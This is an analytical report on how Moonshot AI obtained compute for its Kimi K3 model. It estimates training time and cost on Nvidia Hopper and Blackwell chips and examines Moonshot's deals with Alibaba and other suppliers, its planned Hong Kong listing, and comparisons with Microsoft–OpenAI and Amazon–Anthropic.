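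Alternatively, Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Blackwells and may use Alibaba's Hoppers mostly to answer users. The H20s it reportedly uses for serving are Hoppers. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 H20s, so 20,000 would make at most about 310 groups. If Alibaba's chips are H20s, its denial and The Information's report are both true, and Bloomberg's sources are wrong only about the chip model. However, no source connects Alibaba with Moonshot's H20s.

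Moonshot reportedly went to some trouble to assemble its Blackwells, which is some evidence for this second arrangement. On paper, 20,000 H200s are as fast as roughly 1,100 eight-chip B300 servers. If Moonshot had already had that many H200s in one place and free for training, it would have had much less reason to join up servers from two companies, neither of which had enough alone. It may have wanted the Blackwells anyway, because each has more memory than an H200 and K3 is very large. But the effort makes more sense if Alibaba's chips were slower, spread over several sites or busy serving Kimi's users.

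Both arrangements assume that the reports about Blackwells are accurate, and Moonshot has contested at least one of them. In November Bloomberg reported on documents for a rental of 32 B300 servers in China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If the Blackwell reports are wrong, it is much more likely that K3 was trained on Alibaba's Hoppers. The Alibaba agreement does not depend on those reports, because Moonshot would need many chips to serve its users whichever ones it used for K3.

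## What 20,000 Hopper chips could do for Kimi K3

The reports disagree about which chips trained K3, but outsiders can still estimate how much computation the training took and how long 20,000 Hopper chips would need to do it. The estimate depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Of these, Moonshot has published only the size.

### The design of K3

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which uses 104 billion of them for each token. The number of these active parameters largely determines how much compute training takes. The K2 column below draws on *Kimi K2* (2025). The exact sizes for K3 come from Tim Rots (2026), a programmer who rebuilt the design from the report and matched its parameter counts to within 0.1%.

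| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | Not disclosed |

Training on each token therefore takes a bit more than three times as much compute as it did with K2. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, by contrast, has 49 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

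K3's design avoids much of the compute that long inputs could have required. A standard model compares every token with all the earlier ones, which means about a trillion comparisons for a million tokens. K3 does this in only 24 of its 93 layers. In the other 69, it keeps a summary of the earlier text that stays the same size however long the text gets.

Moonshot says these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Its July 2026 statement defines efficiency as the intelligence it gets from each unit of compute. By this measure, K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times as many operations to produce an equally good model. Training K3 still takes all the operations that its size and training text require.

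Moonshot has said much less about hardware. It has not disclosed the number or type of chips in the main training run, the chip-hours or the number of tokens, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技, 2026), in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, took Moonshot's disclosures to point to Nvidia chips made for export and to a second, unnamed supplier. But Moonshot's launch post mentions the H200 and the unnamed supplier's chips as part of a benchmark of the finished model, in which K3 and its rivals had up to 24 hours to write faster code for those chips.

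The H20 is a slightly better clue. Moonshot says FlashKDA, the software that runs K3's 69 less compute-intensive layers, helped support the model's training, and it chose the H20 to demonstrate the software's speed. But it measured how fast the chip processes a user's prompt, which matters mostly when serving the model.

### From parameters to days

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

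Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For K2 this gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many, K3's total is 1.9 × 10²⁵, about six times K2's. The rule slightly understates the total because it ignores the comparisons between tokens, which add the most operations in the last stages of training, when Moonshot lengthened the texts from 8,000 tokens to a million.

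An H200 can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 35% utilisation, 20,000 H200s perform 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would finish the training run in 31 days. The same number of H20s would take 210 days. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

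| Assumptions | Operations | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens, 35% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 31 days | 210 days |
| 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 days | 108 days |
| 50 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 52 days | 349 days |
| 25% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 44 days | 293 days |
| 45% utilisation | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 24 days | 163 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 105 days |

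The number of training tokens is the biggest unknown. The lower figure in the table is what Moonshot used for K2. The higher one would give K3 roughly as many tokens per active parameter as K2 had. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers K3 "very likely overtrained", meaning that Moonshot used more text than would give the best model for the compute. Developers often do this on purpose, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Overtraining would favour the higher figures, but the post relied on a guess of 65 billion active parameters, well below the real number.

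The 35% figure is better supported. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024) says that the main training run took 2.664 million H800 hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters. By the same rule, that is 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the maximum. K3 is larger than V3 and harder to train efficiently, so Moonshot may have achieved a lower percentage.

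DeepSeek also did much of that calculation in 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Its 35% of the 16-bit maximum therefore includes any gain from 8-bit arithmetic, so the last row of the table is a best case. Moonshot says it adapted K3 to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers from the fine-tuning stage onward, after the main run. It also compressed some stored results to 8 bits during training, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

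### The H800's slower links

An H800 calculates as fast as an H200, so the H200 column applies to it too, unless its slower links hold it back. Most of the difficult traffic in a model like K3 comes from the experts. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its 16 experts, and the results have to travel back. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, work out how long this takes compared with the experts' own calculations. Leaving out a small correction, their formula is:

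Sending time ÷ calculating time ≈ (P × F) ÷ (6 × m × B)

P is the number of bytes sent out and back for each number in the token's data, F is the chip's calculating speed, m is the width of an expert (3,072 in K3) and B is the speed of the link in one direction. If P is three bytes and the chip calculates at half its maximum speed, sending data within a server takes about 40% as long as calculating on H800s and 18% as long on H200s. A chip can send data for one batch of tokens while it calculates another, so in principle the sending need not add any time on either chip.

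Traffic between servers is a bigger problem. Those links were about four times slower in DeepSeek's H800 cluster, and at that speed sending data would take 1.6 times as long as calculating. An H200 cluster with the same network between servers would have the same problem. DeepSeek reduced it by sending each token to at most four servers. K3 shrinks the data first, from 7,168 numbers per token to 3,584, so sending it to 16 experts creates no more traffic than sending the full-size data to K2's eight. But K3 has 1.5 times as many layers as K2, and the exchange happens in nearly all of them.

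The H800 also has less memory than the H200. K3's parameters take up 5.56 terabytes in 16-bit form, enough to fill 70 H800s, and all the data that training must hold in memory comes to tens of terabytes. Twenty thousand chips have ample room for that, but each copy of the model needs more H800s than H200s, which adds traffic between chips. If these drawbacks together cut utilisation from 35% to 30%, the run would take 37 days. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the penalty for using H800s is about that size or smaller.

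### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

The 31 days cover only one training run that succeeds the first time. Moonshot reported that K2's training had none of the sudden jumps in error that can force a developer to repeat work, but the company first had to find a design for K3, which takes many smaller runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has compared MiniMax's and Zhipu's final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Moonshot has not published such accounts. If K3's final run used a quarter of the compute that went into developing it, the whole effort would have occupied 20,000 H200s for about four months.

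After the main training run, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems. It trained nine specialist versions of K3, covering three kinds of work at three levels of effort, and then used all nine to train a single model. Generating an answer takes only two operations per active parameter per token, but memory speed limits how fast the chips can do it. At an assumed 5% utilisation, 20,000 H200s would need about two and a half days to generate each trillion tokens. H20s would take only slightly longer, because their memory is nearly as fast.

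Serving users also takes chips. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. A typical request contained 142,000 input tokens, and the server's output stopped rising at about eight simultaneous sessions, when its memory was full. Based on memory alone, a group of 64 H200s, the smallest Moonshot recommends for K3, could handle about 67 such sessions. At that rate, 20,000 H200s could handle about 20,000 sessions, and 20,000 H20s about 13,000. These estimates are very rough, and ordinary chats need far less memory, but they help show how a popular coding model could use up a large cluster within days of its launch.

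The newsletter Interconnects argues that Chinese developers, though they have far less compute than American ones, can put a larger share of it into training because AI caught on later in China. That conflicts with Lin Junyang's remark in January that serving customers used up most of the Qwen team's compute. The newsletter's argument may have held for Moonshot while it was developing K3, when Kimi's audience had shrunk, but it clearly did not in the week after the launch.

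### What the cluster would cost to rent

In December 2024, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per H800 hour when it estimated V3's cost. Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba has disclosed this as its price, but it looks reasonable for a faster Hopper chip. An H200 bought for $30,000 to $35,000 and used for four years costs $0.86 to $1.00 an hour, before networking, the building, electricity and any profit for Alibaba.

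At $2 per chip-hour, the 15 million chip-hours of K3's main run would cost $30 million. Including the experiments would bring the total to four times that, or $120 million.

| Price per chip-hour | K3's main run on H200s | 20,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $15m | $175m |
| $2 | $30m | $350m |
| $3 | $45m | $526m |

At $2 per chip-hour, Alibaba's 2024 cloud credits would have paid for about 13 runs like K3's main training run. It is not known whether Moonshot spent any of them on K3, and it had two years of earlier Kimi models to spend them on first.

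The same run would take 101 million chip-hours on H20s, so an H20 would have to rent for about $0.30 an hour to match the training cost of an H200 at $2 an hour. The H20's fast memory makes it worth much more than that for serving models. A cloud company with both kinds of chip would therefore lose money by training on its H20s, and a start-up paying the market price would be foolish to rent them for training.

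### Which chips could have trained K3

K3's timeline is another problem for the H20. According to Tencent Technology, K3 compresses its tokens' data with a technique that Nvidia proposed in January 2026. It also balances the load between experts with a method that a Moonshot researcher published in February. If Moonshot settled on the design only in January, it had at most 196 days before the launch on 16 July to finish both the main run and the reinforcement learning, so a main run of 210 days would have been too long.

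This makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that 20,000 H20s did the main run alone. Moonshot may have been using both techniques before anyone published them. H20s may also achieve higher utilisation than H200s, because their links are fast relative to their computing speed, so they spend less time idle. At 45% utilisation, the main run would take 163 days, leaving about a month for everything else. The run would fit easily if it used only 15.5 trillion tokens.

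The chips could have been H200s or H800s. If the run took only a month, Alibaba could have received licensed H200s as late as April and still had time to help train K3. Moonshot also did not need all 20,000 chips. Five thousand H200s could have finished the main run in about four months, and Tencent Technology guesses that Moonshot had several thousand Hopper-class chips or their equivalent.

The main run would have needed even fewer Blackwell chips. About 290 eight-chip B300 servers could have done it in four months at the same utilisation, although servers scattered over several data centres would have been slower. The 32 B300 servers in the documents that Moonshot disputes would have taken nearly three years, so even if the documents are genuine, Moonshot must have trained K3 mainly on other hardware.

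The calculation cannot show whether the chips were H800s or H200s, because the difference in their links changes the result by less than the uncertainty about tokens does. It also cannot show who owned them. A few thousand fast Hoppers would have been enough, and Moonshot could have rented those from Alibaba, another cloud company or several at once.

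## Moonshot's other suppliers, its planned listing and its rivalry with Qwen, August to December 2026

Moonshot needed only a few thousand fast Hopper chips to train K3 and can serve the model from many sites, so in principle it could manage without Alibaba. Between August and November 2026 it reportedly looked for chips in western China, Indonesia and Europe, but there is little sign that it got many.

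### The B300 servers in Qingyang

Moonshot had wanted more Blackwell chips since at least July, when two people told The Information that it was looking for them to train K4. On 10 November Bloomberg reported on financing documents describing an August deal to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China. According to Stan, the rent is 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States.

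At eight chips per server, 32 servers would give Moonshot 256 B300s. That is 1.3% of a 20,000-chip cluster by count, but each B300 is faster than a Hopper. By rated speed, the 256 chips equal about 580 H200s, or 3% of a cluster of 20,000 H200s. If Alibaba's chips are H20s, the B300s equal about 3,900 of them, nearly a fifth of the cluster. Moonshot could use the servers for experiments or for fine-tuning an existing model, but it could not have trained K3 on them, because K3 came out the month before the deal.

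Stan identifies the servers' owner as Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that distributes DJI drones, according to its website. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to buy the servers, and pledged both them and the Moonshot contract as security. The seller deals mainly in alcoholic drinks and had recently moved into AI. The documents do not show where the seller got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence for them. Nvidia and Super Micro both said they do no business with the companies involved.

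Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. This could well be true, since a little-known company asking a bank for 200 million yuan has a strong reason to exaggerate or invent a contract with a famous tenant. But Moonshot could also have rented the servers through an intermediary, in which case it would have no direct relationship with Lingmeixin. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, but whoever removed it could have been correcting a false entry or hiding a true one.

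If the documents are genuine, the price, more than the number of chips, suggests that Moonshot could not get enough Blackwells from its largest cloud supplier. According to them, Moonshot agreed to pay a drone distributor $253,000 in rent for each B300. Stan does not give the length of the contract, but the rent would be $9.63 per chip-hour over three years or $5.78 over five. A B300 does the work of 2.3 H200s, so an hour of one H200's computing would cost between $2.50 and $4.20, compared with the $2 assumed earlier for Alibaba's chips.

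### Europe and Indonesia

Moonshot was also discussing a much larger deal in Europe. CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one data centre there to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot wanted Blackwells, mainly to serve users, but also asked about capacity for training. If the chips were B300s, 8,000 of them would be about as fast as 18,000 H200s. The deal would have given Moonshot a second supplier almost as large as Alibaba, even if all of Alibaba's chips are fast Hoppers.

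Hess (2026) pointed out on 6 November, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that US law did not stop cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers. Ten days later, the US government released its rule on remote access. About 330 B300s reach the rule's limit for "significant" compute, and the European cluster would be 24 times the limit. Moonshot dropped its $150 million deal in Indonesia that month.

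The table compares these deals with the Alibaba agreement. The H200 equivalents are calculations based on 16-bit speed.

| Supplier | Chips | Equivalent in H200s | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 20,000 Hoppers | 3,000 if they are H20s; 20,000 if H200s or H800s | Alibaba denies that they are H200s |
| Lingmeixin, in Qingyang | 256 B300s | 580 | Moonshot disputes the documents |
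| A European data centre | At least 8,000 Blackwells | 18,000 | In talks in early November; would now probably need a US licence |
| A data centre in Indonesia | $150 million deal | Unknown | Moonshot dropped the deal |

Alibaba's bargaining position improved in November because the American rule made large rentals abroad much harder and Nvidia announced in the same week that it would stop shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Anyone who already had thousands of Hoppers in the country could expect to find customers to rent them. Moonshot could still get small clusters elsewhere, but replacing 20,000 fast Hoppers had become very hard.

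### Suppliers inside China

Moonshot has more choice when it comes to serving users. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend chips also supported K3 when Moonshot released the model's parameters in late July. Engineers had adapted the software so that K3 runs on these chips, which removes much of the work Moonshot would have to do before renting them, though it does not mean that Moonshot rents any.

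Tencent and China Mobile, which also own shares in Moonshot, both run large cloud businesses and could supply it with computing power. Each would benefit if Moonshot relied less on Alibaba. No report names either as a supplier of chips for Kimi. China Mobile is state-owned, and Beijing's order that state-funded data centres use domestic chips probably limits what it can offer. Chinese chips would probably suit Moonshot better for answering users than for training K4.

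K3's open weights also relieve the pressure on Moonshot's compute. Once the weights were public, many other companies began serving the model on their own chips, as Tom's Hardware noted while Moonshot still had a waiting list for subscriptions. Customers who can't get Kimi from Moonshot can use one of these hosts instead. This protects Kimi's popularity when Moonshot is short of compute, but Moonshot earns nothing from those customers unless the host has agreed to pay it.

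Moonshot appears to depend on Alibaba mainly for large numbers of Nvidia chips to train on, assuming those chips are H800s or H200s. If they are H20s, Moonshot uses them mostly to serve its models, which is also the work that Huawei or other hosts could most easily take over. In that case, Moonshot could replace Alibaba over a year or so, and some other company would hold the chips needed to train K4.

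### The talks with American clouds

Reuters reported on 26 August that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). It had outlined the same terms for other major customers that use the model. An agreement would be the first big revenue-sharing deal between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud provider.

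Such a deal would reduce Moonshot's need for chips. If an American customer spends $100 on Kimi and Moonshot serves that customer itself, it keeps the full amount but has to pay for compute, the scarcest thing it buys. If Microsoft serves the customer, Moonshot receives $30 and uses none of its own chips. It can then use any capacity freed at Alibaba for subscribers in China or for experiments. The American rule on remote access would probably not apply, because the cloud would be serving its own customers instead of renting chips to Moonshot.

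The American clouds also have an advantage over smaller hosts because many large companies already buy their computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. K3 is so large that most businesses would struggle to run it themselves, according to analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Those businesses would have to rent it.

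The two sides still had to settle how to split the revenue, who could see customers' data and how Moonshot could audit the number of tokens used, according to one person cited in a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Without an audit, Moonshot would have to trust each cloud provider's own count to determine what that provider owed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google declined to comment. The talks were at an early stage and were continuing in early September.

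American politics may be a larger obstacle than the price. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that Chinese companies that covertly copied American models could face sanctions and a trade blacklist. Full Treasury sanctions would stop American cloud companies from paying Moonshot. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. A cloud company's lawyers would still have to consider that the US government might ban the payments soon after the contract began.

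### The Hong Kong filing

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported. The company had denied an August rumour about its plans but declined to comment this time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). China Money Network puts the target at $3 billion, while Constantin's *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank are among the advisers. There were reports a week later that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai, because it needed cash and many companies were already waiting to list in Hong Kong (Ruberry, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, 2026). By November it was planning to list in Hong Kong early in 2027.

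Constantin argues that export controls restricted China's access to chips but not to capital. Moonshot's position supports this. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $3 billion would rent 20,000 chips for more than eight years. A lack of money no longer kept Moonshot from finding a second large supplier, although its money might help it outbid others for any chips left on the market.

Before filing to list in Hong Kong, Moonshot had to become a Chinese company legally. Chinese start-ups have usually raised dollars by selling foreign investors shares in a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands. Moonshot dismantled its overseas holding company after new moves by Chinese regulators, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Investors are exchanging their old shares for shares in the Beijing company, which probably explains why its official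 shareholder records looked so odd in the summer.

The move affects when Alibaba could take its profit. Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling shares they held before a listing until a year after trading begins. If Moonshot lists in early 2027, Alibaba will have to keep its shares until early 2028.

#### Disclosures about Alibaba in a prospectus

Hong Kong's listing rules should eventually reveal a good deal about the chip agreement. They treat anyone with at least 10% of the votes as a "connected person", because such a shareholder could push the company into contracts that favour it over other shareholders. Alibaba would qualify on any published estimate of its stake, including Sina's 15%. Its cloud contract with Moonshot would then be a continuing connected transaction, and Moonshot would normally have to describe it in the prospectus, including:

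- the services Alibaba provides and how the two companies set the price
- how long the contract lasts, usually no more than three years
- a yearly cap on the amount Moonshot may pay, in money
- what Moonshot paid in previous years

The yearly cap would be the most useful figure for outsiders. Twenty thousand chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about 2.3 billion yuan a year, so a cap of 200 million yuan would rule out an arrangement of that size at anything near a market price. A cap of several billion yuan would support the account given by Bloomberg's sources, although it could also cover fewer chips at a higher price, or storage and other services.

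Moonshot would also have to state what share of its purchases comes from its largest supplier and from its five largest together, and whether any shareholder with more than 5% has an interest in them. Outsiders could then put a percentage on Moonshot's dependence on these suppliers for the first time. Hong Kong prospectuses often call suppliers "Supplier A" and "Supplier B", but a company cannot hide a contract with a connected person so easily. The rules do not require Moonshot to name the chip model or give the data centre's address.

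Large connected transactions normally need a vote of independent shareholders, which would exclude Alibaba. The exchange often waives the vote for contracts already in place at listing, if the prospectus describes them fully. But when Alibaba's contract expires, other shareholders could refuse to renew it on terms that favour Alibaba. The listing would therefore give Moonshot's founders a good reason to turn down a bad offer from their largest cloud supplier.

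None of this is public yet, because the filing is confidential. Moonshot will have to publish a near-final prospectus after it passes the exchange's hearing.

### Alibaba's three interests

Alibaba rents chips to Moonshot, owns shares in it and competes with it through Qwen. The rent is worth by far the least of the three. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster brings in $350 million a year. If each dollar of service costs Alibaba 60 cents to provide, as in the earlier example, its annual profit is $140 million.

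In September Moonshot was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion before the new investment. Alibaba's estimated stake of 21% to 25% would be worth roughly $10 billion to $13 billion at that price, far more than a year's profit from the cluster. A change of just over 1% in Moonshot's valuation would change the value of the stake by as much as that profit. Such values can fall quickly. Zhipu, another of Alibaba's holdings, was valued at $80 billion in June, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026), and at $66 billion by September, according to China Money Network.

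On these figures, Alibaba would be foolish to cut Moonshot's chip supply to help Qwen. Doing so could damage a stake worth over $10 billion, and the prospectus might oblige Moonshot to explain why its compute had fallen. But nobody outside Alibaba knows how much Qwen is worth to the company. Qwen brings customers to Alibaba's wholly owned cloud business, which is far larger than Moonshot.

#### Kimi and Qwen since July

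Bloomberg reported in July that some Alibaba employees were disappointed. Their reaction is understandable, since the Qwen team was short of compute for research while Alibaba was apparently renting thousands of chips to a competitor. But if Kimi passed Qwen with similar resources, as Bloomberg's sources said, Moonshot did it through better engineering, and taking away Moonshot's chips would not have made Qwen a better model.

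Alibaba released an updated version of Qwen3.8-Max on 2 September. On 22 September it presented what it called China's most powerful AI chip and plans for more powerful models, according to an Associated Press story in the Deccan Chronicle, *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026). If the chip is as good as Alibaba says, it could ease the competition between Qwen and Moonshot for the same Nvidia hardware. Alibaba could also move some of Moonshot's work onto the chip, which would give Moonshot more compute. But Moonshot would have to adapt its software to Alibaba's design, which would make it more expensive to leave Alibaba.

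Moonshot answered in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported that it beat the leading models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He expected it to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November. Franzen does not list Qwen among the models it overtook, which suggests that Qwen was not the leading rival.

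Alibaba Cloud has helped its customers use Kimi. It supported K3 from the day the parameters came out, as Huawei did. Refusing to support K3 would have achieved little, because the parameters were free and customers could have gone to Huawei instead.

#### Whether Alibaba gains when Kimi wins a customer

The answer depends on which model the customer would otherwise have used and whose chips now run the model. In this invented example, a customer spends $100 a year on an AI model. The chips needed cost Alibaba $30 to run, and any cloud would rent them to Moonshot for $50. Alibaba owns 20% of Moonshot, roughly the low end of what it would have after a listing. A cloud that hosts Kimi itself pays Moonshot 30% of the revenue, the most that Moonshot reportedly sought from the American companies. It is not known whether Alibaba pays anything like this. The table leaves out research, staff and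 tax.

| What the customer uses | Alibaba's profit from its cloud | Alibaba's 20% of Moonshot's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on Alibaba Cloud | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| Kimi on Alibaba Cloud | $40 | $6 | $46 |
| Kimi from Moonshot, on Alibaba's chips | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Kimi from Moonshot, on another supplier's chips | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Kimi on an American cloud | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| Another developer's model on another cloud | $0 | $0 | $0 |

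Alibaba loses $40 when a customer leaves Qwen for a Kimi subscription that runs on Alibaba's chips, and gains $30 when the customer comes from DeepSeek or Anthropic. It makes a net gain as long as fewer than 43% of Kimi's new subscribers would otherwise have chosen Qwen (30 ÷ 70). If Moonshot serves them on another company's chips, this threshold drops to 14%. Alibaba therefore has a strong reason to insist that the companies it invests in use its cloud.

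A shortage of chips weakens the case for Kimi. If other customers would rent every chip Alibaba has, Alibaba earns the $20 of rental profit whether or not Moonshot rents them. Using the chips for Qwen is then worth an extra $50, while a new Kimi subscriber is worth only the $10 from the shares. Alibaba therefore gains from new Kimi subscribers only if fewer than 20% of them would otherwise have chosen Qwen. China was short of good Nvidia chips throughout 2026, so this calculation is probably the more accurate one.

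Neither company publishes figures on where Kimi's customers come from. Many foreign customers probably chose Kimi over an expensive American model, and Alibaba gains from them in every version of the example. Chinese businesses that already use Alibaba Cloud are more likely to be customers Qwen has lost. The $10 is also a rise in the value of shares, which doesn't appear in the Qwen team's results. The team's disappointment would make sense even if Kimi's success were good for Alibaba as a whole.

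### The Megaspeed records

On 1 December Reuters reported on another part of Alibaba's chip supply, after reviewing internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have investigated over suspected smuggling. The records cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars.

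One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another shows an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement under which customers use chips in overseas data centres without buying them. Other entries cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters had reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia.

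Reuters gives the number of systems but not of chips. Both entries work out at about $3.5 million per system. That would be over $430,000 per chip for an eight-chip server, more than ten times the price of an H200, but a much more believable $48,000 or so per chip for one of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets. If the systems are cabinets, the 440 in the second entry contain nearly 32,000 Blackwells. At the B300's speed, they equal about 72,000 H200s, more than three times the largest cluster that Alibaba could be renting to Moonshot under the reported agreement. The 615 systems may include some or all of the 440, so adding the two could count some systems twice.

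On 23 November the US government put Apex and Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over concerns that they might divert advanced equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputed Apex's blacklisting and said it had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. It did not respond to Reuters about the records. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

The records do not show any hardware reaching China, and renting chips abroad was generally legal when the companies made these deals. But a separate Bloomberg story described a cabinet of GB300 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, who once controlled Megaspeed, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). As in Qingyang, the chips came to light because they had been pledged for a loan. Shuoyao, the company that pledged them, said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial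 cooperation".

Nothing public connects Megaspeed's systems with Moonshot. The records do not show who used the computing power, and the systems in the second Apex entry are Blackwells, whereas Bloomberg described Moonshot's 20,000 chips as Hoppers. The White House's claim that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand does not establish a link to the projects there, because many companies rent chips in Thailand. Alibaba also had an obvious use of its own for this capacity, since it was reportedly already training models in South-East Asia.

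The records make one explanation of Alibaba's denial a little more plausible, namely that it was renting H200s to Moonshot that another company owned abroad. Apex's deals show that Alibaba obtained foreign-owned chips on a very large scale, but they are not evidence that it passed any of them on to Moonshot. The blacklisting may still affect Moonshot. If Alibaba loses capacity in South-East Asia, the Qwen team will want more of the Nvidia chips that Alibaba has left, including any it now rents to Moonshot.

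## How the arrangement compares with Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon–Anthropic at the end of 2026

When the *Financial Times* compared Alibaba's 2024 investment in Moonshot with Microsoft's in OpenAI, OpenAI could rent compute only from Microsoft. By December 2026, OpenAI had very large contracts with three suppliers, and Anthropic had committed to minimum spending with three cloud providers. Moonshot spent that autumn looking for a second large supplier of Nvidia chips, apparently without success.

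### OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft

At the start of 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on any new computing capacity OpenAI needed. It gave this up on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company after the restructuring, worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, it would have held 32.5%.

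OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft. In effect, Microsoft had exchanged a claim on all of OpenAI's future business for a fixed amount of it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032, and it could now pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. The agreement also newly allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

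Under the October terms, Microsoft was still the only company with a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Azure was still the only cloud that could host OpenAI's API. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, but will no longer receive a share of Microsoft's revenue. New OpenAI products still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

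OpenAI quickly used its freedom to buy compute elsewhere, signing a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025. In February 2026 the two companies announced that they would add $100 billion to the contract and that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion, about a third of the total, with Microsoft. These are face values that include "up to" amounts, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so OpenAI may spend much less.

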